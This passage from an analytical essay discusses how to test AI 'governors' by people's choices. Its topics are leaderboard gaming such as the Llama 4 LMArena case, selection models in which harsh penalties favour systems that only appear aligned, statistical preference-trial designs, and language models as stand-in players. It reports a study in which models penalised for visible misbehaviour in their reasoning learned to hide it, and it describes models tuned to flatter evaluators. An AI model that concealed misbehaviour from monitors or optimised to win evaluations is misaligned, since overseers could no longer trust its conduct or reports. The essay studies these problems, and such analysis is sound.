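Holding new votes removes the effect of luck, but it can't correct for a model built to please voters. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 reached second place on LMArena. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that Meta's public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference".

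Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training a model on the leaderboard's own data. As they raised the share of this data in training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test resembling the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI judges this test, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

In a statement on X, quoted by The Decoder, the leaderboard's operators wrote that if testing helps models optimise for users' preferences, "that's a positive thing". They are right if the goal is to satisfy preferences. But the proposed test treats people's choices as evidence that a governor is aligned, and that evidence becomes weaker the more directly a company optimises its governor to be chosen.

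The rules have since become stricter. As of April 2026, under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes. A company that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Companies can still test several versions privately.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. The organiser of a governor test could adopt both rules and run the winner again with new people before announcing what share of people chose it.

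### When selection favours looking aligned

Two theoretical papers from late 2026 consider what happens if selection continues over many generations of AI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that can each spend their resources on copying themselves or give up a fraction *c* of them to help people. In each generation, a failure hits all copies of a system at once with probability *p*. People then restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*.

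Helping people therefore works like insurance, with a cost in normal times and a benefit after a failure. If AI systems can't recover on their own and people give them no other reward, selection favours some helpfulness only when *s* is greater than

$$\frac{(1-p)c + p}{(1-p)c + 2p}$$

If failures occur in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of resources, people must judge with an accuracy of at least about 0.86 for selection to favour helpfulness. Less accurate judges restore too many unhelpful systems. Even with perfect judgement, selection favours helping only 20% of the time. If systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can restore them, selection favours not helping at all.

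Punishing unhelpful systems seems an obvious solution, but Lo and Zhao show that harsh penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply. An example simpler than their model shows how. Let evaluators be right 80% of the time about both helpful systems and openly selfish ones, while a third type spends some of its resources on always passing the evaluation. The table gives each type's average growth for different penalties on systems that fail:

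| | No penalty | Lose half of growth | Lose all growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people | 8 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Openly selfish | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Selfish but always passes | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A moderate penalty favours the helpful type, but under the harshest penalty the helpful type loses so much from mistaken judgements that faking becomes the best strategy. Losing members is a penalty of this kind, so a test in which one bad round drives everybody away could favour governors that are good at hiding bad rounds.

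There is some evidence of such behaviour in real systems. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and continued it.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies a simulated economy with no human control. AI farmers grow barley or hops, trade with each other to make beer, and decide how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. A farmer's chance of taking over a vacant farm is proportional to what it invests. If two farmers make equal amounts of beer, one that sends half to humans expands half as fast as one that invests it all, so selfish farmers gradually take over.

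Generous farmers can resist by refusing to trade with selfish ones, because nobody can make beer alone. In simulations with language models, this made sharing last longer, but it still eventually collapsed. The most durable farmers were pragmatic ones, who shared with humans and refused to trade with selfish farmers only while enough others did the same. This defence works only if farmers can read each other's principles before they trade.

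Both papers assume that behaviour passes from one generation to the next and that systems with more resources spread. The pressure against sharing should be weak for a governor that can grow only by attracting members, because sharing is one way to attract them. The pressure becomes much stronger if the governor can pay for its own growth, like the company whose AI workers earned most of its income.

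### When rivals and experience help

Defenders of competition can reply that a rival has a strong reason to expose such tricks. In the example of the expelled members, B receives A's free riders and loses its own best contributors, so B's operator would want everyone to know why. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is an example of such exposure. Researchers at a competing company documented the private testing, and the leaderboard introduced preliminary scores for models tested before release.

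The exposure took time and access to data, though. Cohere first raised its concerns in November 2024, and the paper appeared in April 2025, after an analysis of two million contests. A rival also has little reason to expose something it does itself. All the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested were sycophantic, so no company could criticise another for flattery without inviting the same criticism. And when a governor harms outsiders, exposing the harm wins members for a rival only if those members care about it.

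A second reply is that people learn from experience. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice narrowed disagreements more among people who used AI at least once a week. They suggest that experienced users expect some flattery and allow for it. The GPT-4o update also looked worse after wider use. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI concluded, partly from user feedback, that the model was not behaving as it should.

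People learn best from a choice when its effects soon show up in their own results. A member who pays for newcomers' bonuses can see her earnings fall after her first round. Someone whose AI has persuaded her that she was right in a quarrel gets no such signal, and may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair". People trusted advice less when they were told it came from an AI, but the advice influenced their judgement just as much.

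Members can also leave checking a governor to others, as they can with complaining. Lo and Zhao show that if the benefits are shared equally, selection works against the people who take the trouble to judge AI systems carefully. An organiser may therefore need to pay someone to check the governors.

### A final check or a training goal

How much we can learn from a governor's choice share depends on how its developers trained it. If they trained it to raise the average earnings of everyone affected, its training didn't reward flattery or expelling weak contributors, so its popularity is fairly independent evidence that people like living under it. If they trained it to raise its choice share, training has already reinforced whatever attracts people, and we can't tell from a final vote whether they chose it for good reasons or bad ones.

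Training a governor on people's choices has an advantage, because it can learn to provide things they care about that its designers didn't think to measure. DeepMind trained its 2022 governor on simulated votes, and it learned a sensible rule that people liked. But its later victories in real votes are weaker evidence of alignment than they would be if it had been trained on something else.

The GPT-4o update shows why the final check should use different information from the training. OpenAI trained the model partly on user ratings, then relied on another measure of whether users liked it. After withdrawing the update, the company committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. An organiser who has trained a governor using people's choices could similarly base the final decision on outsiders' losses or on the governor's conduct in a staged emergency.

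A final check can also turn into training if companies use it often enough. A company that enters 27 versions of its governor and keeps the most popular one is selecting for popularity, and so is one that adjusts its governor after every defeat and enters it again. The organiser can limit this by freezing each governor before the test begins and restricting how many times a company may enter.

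## Combining free choice with random assignment

Patients who would choose surgery may respond to it differently from patients who would choose drugs. An ordinary medical trial assigns everyone at random, so it can't show this difference. A survey of patients who chose their own treatment can't separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of who chose it. Medical statisticians have a design that combines choice with random assignment. It suits a test of AI governors well, except that members of a group affect one another's results.

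### The two-stage preference trial

In 1989 the statistician Rücker proposed a trial with two random draws. The first divides the participants into a choice arm and a random arm. People in the choice arm pick their own treatment, while the second draw assigns a treatment to each person in the random arm. Because the participants are divided at random, both arms should contain the same proportion of people who would pick each treatment.

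Suppose a large number of people take part in such a trial of governors A and B, and that, for now, what each person earns depends only on their own governor:

| | Choice arm | Random arm |
|---|---|---|
| Governor A | 70% choose it and earn 30 | Members earn 27 |
| Governor B | 30% choose it and earn 26 | Members earn 27 |

In the choice arm, more people choose A, and its members earn more than B's. In the random arm, the governors are equally good. To see how both can be true, the organiser needs to know what people who choose B would earn on average under A, and what people who choose A would earn on average under B. Neither arm shows these averages directly.

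Of the people assigned to A by lot, 70% would have chosen it anyway, so they should earn 30, like their counterparts in the choice arm. The other 30% would have chosen B and earn an unknown amount *x*. Together they average 27, so

$$27 = 0.7 \times 30 + 0.3x, \qquad x = 20$$

In the same way, if A's choosers earn *y* under B,

$$27 = 0.7y + 0.3 \times 26, \qquad y \approx 27.4$$

| | Under A | Under B |
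|---|---|---|
| People who choose A | 30 | 27.4 |
| People who choose B | 20 | 26 |

People who choose A gain about 2.6 tokens each from having A rather than B, and people who choose B gain 6 each from having B rather than A. More people choose A but each gains less, so the two effects cancel and neither governor is better on average. A's 70% share reflects how many people it suits better. If the organiser declared A the winner and put everyone under it, A's choosers would gain nothing and B's choosers would each lose 6 tokens.

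Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, give a shortcut, which Long, Little and Lin had also derived in 2008. Take the average for the whole choice arm, here 28.8, subtract the random-arm average under B, and divide by the share who chose A:

$$\frac{28.8 - 27}{0.7} \approx 2.6$$

This is what A's choosers gain from having A instead of B.

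The method gives exact answers only when there are two governors. With three, the average earnings of people randomly assigned to A combine one known average, for those who would choose A, with two unknown ones, for those who would choose B or C. Suppose 50% of people choose A and earn an average of 30 tokens, 30% choose B, 20% choose C, and people randomly assigned to A average 27 tokens. If everyone must earn between 10 and 40 tokens, those who would choose B could average anywhere from 13.3 to 33.3 under A. Knox and colleagues narrow such ranges by asking everyone beforehand what they would choose, without assuming that people would act on their answers.

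*Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* (Walter, Turner et al., 2017) splits the results of a two-stage trial into three effects. The treatment effect is the difference between the governors' results in the random arm, which is zero here. The selection effect is the difference between A's choosers and B's choosers, averaged over both governors. A's choosers average 28.7 tokens and B's choosers 23, so the selection effect is 5.7 tokens. The preference effect is the average of the two groups' gains from getting their own choice, about 4.3 tokens.

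Walter and colleagues also deal with people who have no preference between treatments. In one trial they analysed, this was 69% of the choice arm. Many people may also have no preference between two unfamiliar governors, and making them choose would mix them at random with the people who do. It is better to let them say they have no preference, assign them a governor at random, and treat them as a third group. But according to a results summary from PCORI, an American institute that funds medical research, the design may be of little use when many people are undecided.

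A lopsided choice also makes it harder to estimate *x*, the average that people who chose B would have earned under A. The organiser finds *x* by dividing by the share who chose B, so an error of 1 token in the random arm's average becomes an error of 3.3 tokens in *x* if that share is 30%, and 10 tokens if it is 10%. By Walter and colleagues' formula, a trial with two equal arms needs about 1.5 times as many people at 70–30 as at 50–50 to measure the preference effect equally well, and four times as many at ten to two.

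### Why a shared pot breaks the formula

The derivation assumes that A's choosers earn 30 under A in both arms. This is usually false in a group game, because they live only with each other in the choice arm but with everybody in the random arm.

In the sorting example, two governors had identical rules, but six generous players earned 29.6 tokens each under A and six cautious players earned 22.4 each under B. That example can serve as the choice arm. In the random arm, each governor gets three players of each kind. If generous players contribute only 10 tokens instead of 16 in mixed groups, and cautious players still contribute 4, the average contribution falls to 7 tokens and average earnings are 24.2 under both governors.

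The formula then gives these results:

| | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| Generous players, who chose A | 29.6 | 26 |
| Cautious players, who chose B | 18.8 | 22.4 |

The governors are the same, so the 3.6 tokens that each kind of player seems to gain from its own governor don't come from fit. The cautious players assigned to A actually earned 27.2 tokens, not 18.8, because they shared a pot with generous players.

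Statisticians call this problem interference. Knox and colleagues rule it out by assuming that nobody's result depends on the treatment other people receive. They also assume that a treatment works equally well whether or not a person chose it, and that assumption can fail too.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested this second assumption with groups of four. Members met in changing pairs, and each decided whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, they got 50 points each, and if both defected, they got 40 each. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 10 and the defector got 60. After ten rounds, everyone voted on a fine that would cut the defector's 60 points to 48. The computer then selected at random whether to count a group's votes or to ignore them and decide itself whether to impose the fine.

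Because everybody had voted, the researchers could compare people who had voted the same way and played under the same rules. The fine's effect on cooperation was 40% larger when the group had chosen it.

Having a say in the rules doesn't always change how people behave. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) had people add up numbers for either a fixed wage or a payment per correct answer. People paid per answer did no better when their group had voted for that scheme than when the computer had picked it. Nobody's earnings in that task depended on anyone else's work, and the researchers suggest that a vote may matter only where people have to anticipate what others will do, as they do with a shared pot.

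### Keeping the members the same

*The Democracy Effect* also offers a correction for groups that vote. Supporters of a rule are overrepresented in the groups that adopt it, so the researchers count supporters and opponents in proportion to their numbers in the whole population. They tested this on simulated groups of five in which voting had no effect on behaviour. A simple comparison still showed an effect in about 85% of the simulations. The correction reduced this false-positive rate to under 6%, close to the 5% expected by chance, but the rate rose to about 15% when members of a group tended to be alike.

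This correction won't work for a test with free movement. After a vote, the losing side still lives under the winning rule, so its opponents can be counted. When people can move, nobody who prefers B lives under A. The correction also can't remove the effect people have on those they live among. The organiser has to create the missing groups, such as people who prefer B but live under A.

To deal with sorting, the organiser can assign whole groups of like-minded people to governors by lot. To add a choice arm, the organiser first tells everyone that their pick of governor might count, then uses the lot to give some groups the governor they picked and to place the others under A or B regardless of their pick.

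Each kind of chooser now appears under both governors, so the organiser can observe all four averages and doesn't need the formula. In the example of identical governors, six generous players pay in 16 tokens and earn 29.6 under either one, so the false appearance of fit disappears.

The groups that got their pick can also be used to study the effect of having a say. If groups that chose A do better under A when their choice counted than when they were assigned to it at random, the difference may come from having had a say or, as Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei suggest, from annoyance at having been overruled. Telling the two apart would require more groups, who weren't asked to choose.

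If the winning governor will later rule everyone, the organiser should also place some mixed groups under each governor, for example seven people who chose A with three who chose B.

### How many people this takes

Members of a group influence one another. A single stubborn free rider, for example, can lower everyone's contributions. A group of six therefore provides only one independent observation. For this reason, Lo Iacono and colleagues tested their results group by group and raised the number of groups in each laboratory from 7 to 12.

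Suppose group averages under the same governor have a standard deviation of about 3 tokens. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2.6 tokens that A's choosers gain from A, the organiser needs about 23 groups of them under each governor. These groups require 276 people who prefer A, which means recruiting almost 400, since 30% will prefer B. Adding another 23 groups of A's choosers whose choice determines their governor would bring the total recruited to about 590.

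When people can move between two governors, each move changes both groups, so the groups are not independent of each other. The unit of analysis is therefore the whole population of people who can move between the same two governors. If twelve people move freely for thirty rounds, they make 360 choices but provide only one independent observation of how such a population behaves.

An organiser who can't afford hundreds of people can still run a smaller test, but it will detect only large differences. For example, people who choose governor B gain 6 tokens from it, and about six groups under each governor would be enough to detect that gain.

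### The whole test in order

The remedies for the separate distortions can go into the same test, but their order matters, because some of them change who lives where:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Opening, 5 rounds | Everyone plays without a governor, which shows how generous each person is |
| Trial, 20 rounds | Everyone spends ten rounds under each governor, in balanced groups, half of them starting with A |
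| Results | Everyone sees what members paid in and earned under both governors |
| Pick and lot | Everyone picks A or B, and the lot decides which groups get their pick |
| Main phase, 30 rounds | All groups stay closed for ten rounds, then people whose pick counted may move every five rounds |
| Paid exit | The organiser offers randomly chosen sums to members who leave |
| Disclosure | Everyone learns what each governor did to outsiders and picks once more |

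Participants try the governors before choosing one, so that their choice is based on experience. Those who choose and those assigned at random must see the same published results, or the organiser would be comparing informed people with uninformed ones. Nobody can move during the closed rounds at the start of the main phase, which keeps the groups that got their choice comparable with the groups assigned at random. After that, people can move, which shows whether they stand by their choices, but they also begin to sort themselves among the governors.

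The round in which people are offered money to leave their governor comes late because the payments change who is in each group. People randomly assigned to a governor they didn't choose should get these offers too. If someone who chose B but was assigned to A now refuses a large sum to leave, her earnings under both governors help show whether A suits her or she has merely adapted to it.

The organiser should record outsiders' losses from the first round, even though members learn about them last. The randomly assigned groups give the fairest comparison of harm, since the same kinds of people live under both governors. But total harm also depends on how many people join, so a governor that does outsiders a little harm per member can do more damage than a crueller one that nobody joins.

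The final pick comes closest to the members' informed preference, at least on the facts the organiser has found. That choice doesn't settle whether the harm is acceptable, so the organiser needs to decide before the test how much harm disqualifies a governor, however many members choose it.

At the pace of the 2006 experiment, 55 rounds would take more than four and a half hours. An AI governor should be quicker than twelve people deciding whom to fine, but the test may still need two sessions, and some people won't come back for the second.

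### Reading the results

Suppose A has the larger choice share. The groups placed by lot, together with the later stages, help to explain why:

| Explanation | Groups with the same members, placed by lot | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | Both kinds of people do better under A | A's share holds or grows after the trial and the published results |
| Fit | Each kind does better under the governor it picked | The split is stable, and both sides want a large payment to leave |
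| Sorting | A is no better for either kind | A's members earn more only while they can choose their company |
| First impression | A is no better, or B is better | A's share depends on its label or on which governor people met first, and shrinks with experience |
| Lock-in | A is no better, or B is better | Newcomers choose B, and many members leave A for a payment that barely covers the cost of moving |

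When people choose freely, merit and sorting can look identical, and only the randomly assigned groups distinguish them. Those groups can't distinguish a first impression from lock-in, because in both cases people favour a governor that does nothing extra for them. Newcomers' choices can distinguish these two, because newcomers are the most open to a first impression but have had no time to become locked in.

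Real results will often fit several rows. Suppose ten of twelve people typically end up under A, both kinds earn 1 token more there, only 55% of newcomers pick it, and three of the ten leave when offered a small payment. A is then slightly better, but much of its lead comes from people staying where they are. A reasonable report would give the 1-token difference and the 55% figure alongside the ten-to-two split.

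Reading the table this way also assumes that earnings are what people care about. If people who chose A know that they earn less under A in every comparison, and still want a large payment to leave, they may value something the organiser didn't measure. The organiser should ask them what it is before calling their choice a mistake.

### Language models as stand-in choosers

A test with 590 people is expensive, so an organiser might want to pilot it with language models instead. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Groups of seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of the 2006 game, with the same payoffs and the same choice between an institution with sanctions and one without. The researchers showed each copy its own last five rounds and every copy's anonymous results.

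| Players | Chose sanctions | Average contribution | Fines per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 2006, last round | 92.9% | About 18 | 1.66 (whole game) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
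| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The models' figures are averages over whole games. An organiser who ran the pilot with Llama would have concluded that nearly everyone wants sanctions, while one who used o1-mini would have concluded that most people avoid them. Within a single model, the share choosing sanctions ranged from 43% to 100% depending on the reasoning setting, though the researchers ran the high setting only once.

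Llama comes close to the human result, but through different behavior. People fined more often than they rewarded, while every model mostly rewarded, and GPT-4o never fined anyone. Models like these might be poor at choosing between a governor that fines and one that pays bonuses. All of them date from early 2025 or before, so the exact shares are weak evidence about current models, but the spread between models is a more lasting reason for caution.

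Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared people with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in each round of a ten-round public goods game. Teo also varied settings such as the randomness of the models' answers, and some settings brought the spread of contributions closer to the human one. But people's contributions fell over the ten rounds, while the models' stayed flat or rose at every size. The models also kept contributing when they knew a round was the last.

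A pilot with such players would underrate any governor that prevents free riding, because cooperation wouldn't collapse without it. Other models have the opposite flaw, and Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which models collapsed into defection in the last round.

Copies of one model can also react to published results in a way that people don't. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose each day between two identical roads that slowed as more drivers used them. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many others might switch to that road, about 96% of the copies avoided it and took the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

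The GPT drivers kept crowding onto one road for 100 rounds, even though any driver on it could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Groups of 20 people who got the same message and warning stayed close to an even split between the roads. Two other families of models shifted in the same direction as GPT but never settled on one road.

The result of choosing a governor, like that of choosing a road, depends on who else makes the same choice. If the participants in a pilot are copies of one model and all choose the same governor after the organiser publishes results, they may have agreed only because they reasoned alike.

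Replacing only some of the people with models doesn't avoid the problem. Ezaki and colleagues also ran groups that mixed people with GPT, and the people increasingly took the road that the models avoided. With 15 models and 5 people, the models' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. An organiser who put one person among eleven models would therefore be measuring how people respond to models.

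Language models are still useful for finding faults in the test. They can show that an instruction is ambiguous, that the software records a payment incorrectly, or that a governor pays out more than the pot contains. They can also search for ways to exploit a governor, and any exploit they find is real even if a typical person wouldn't have thought of it.

An organiser could check models against people before relying on them to predict a choice share. Lo Iacono and colleagues have published their data and software, so the models can play the same game as 1,008 people in seven cities. The organiser should also change the payoffs and rename the institutions, because the 2006 experiment and its result may be in a model's training data. People would then need to play the altered game too, to provide new data for comparison.
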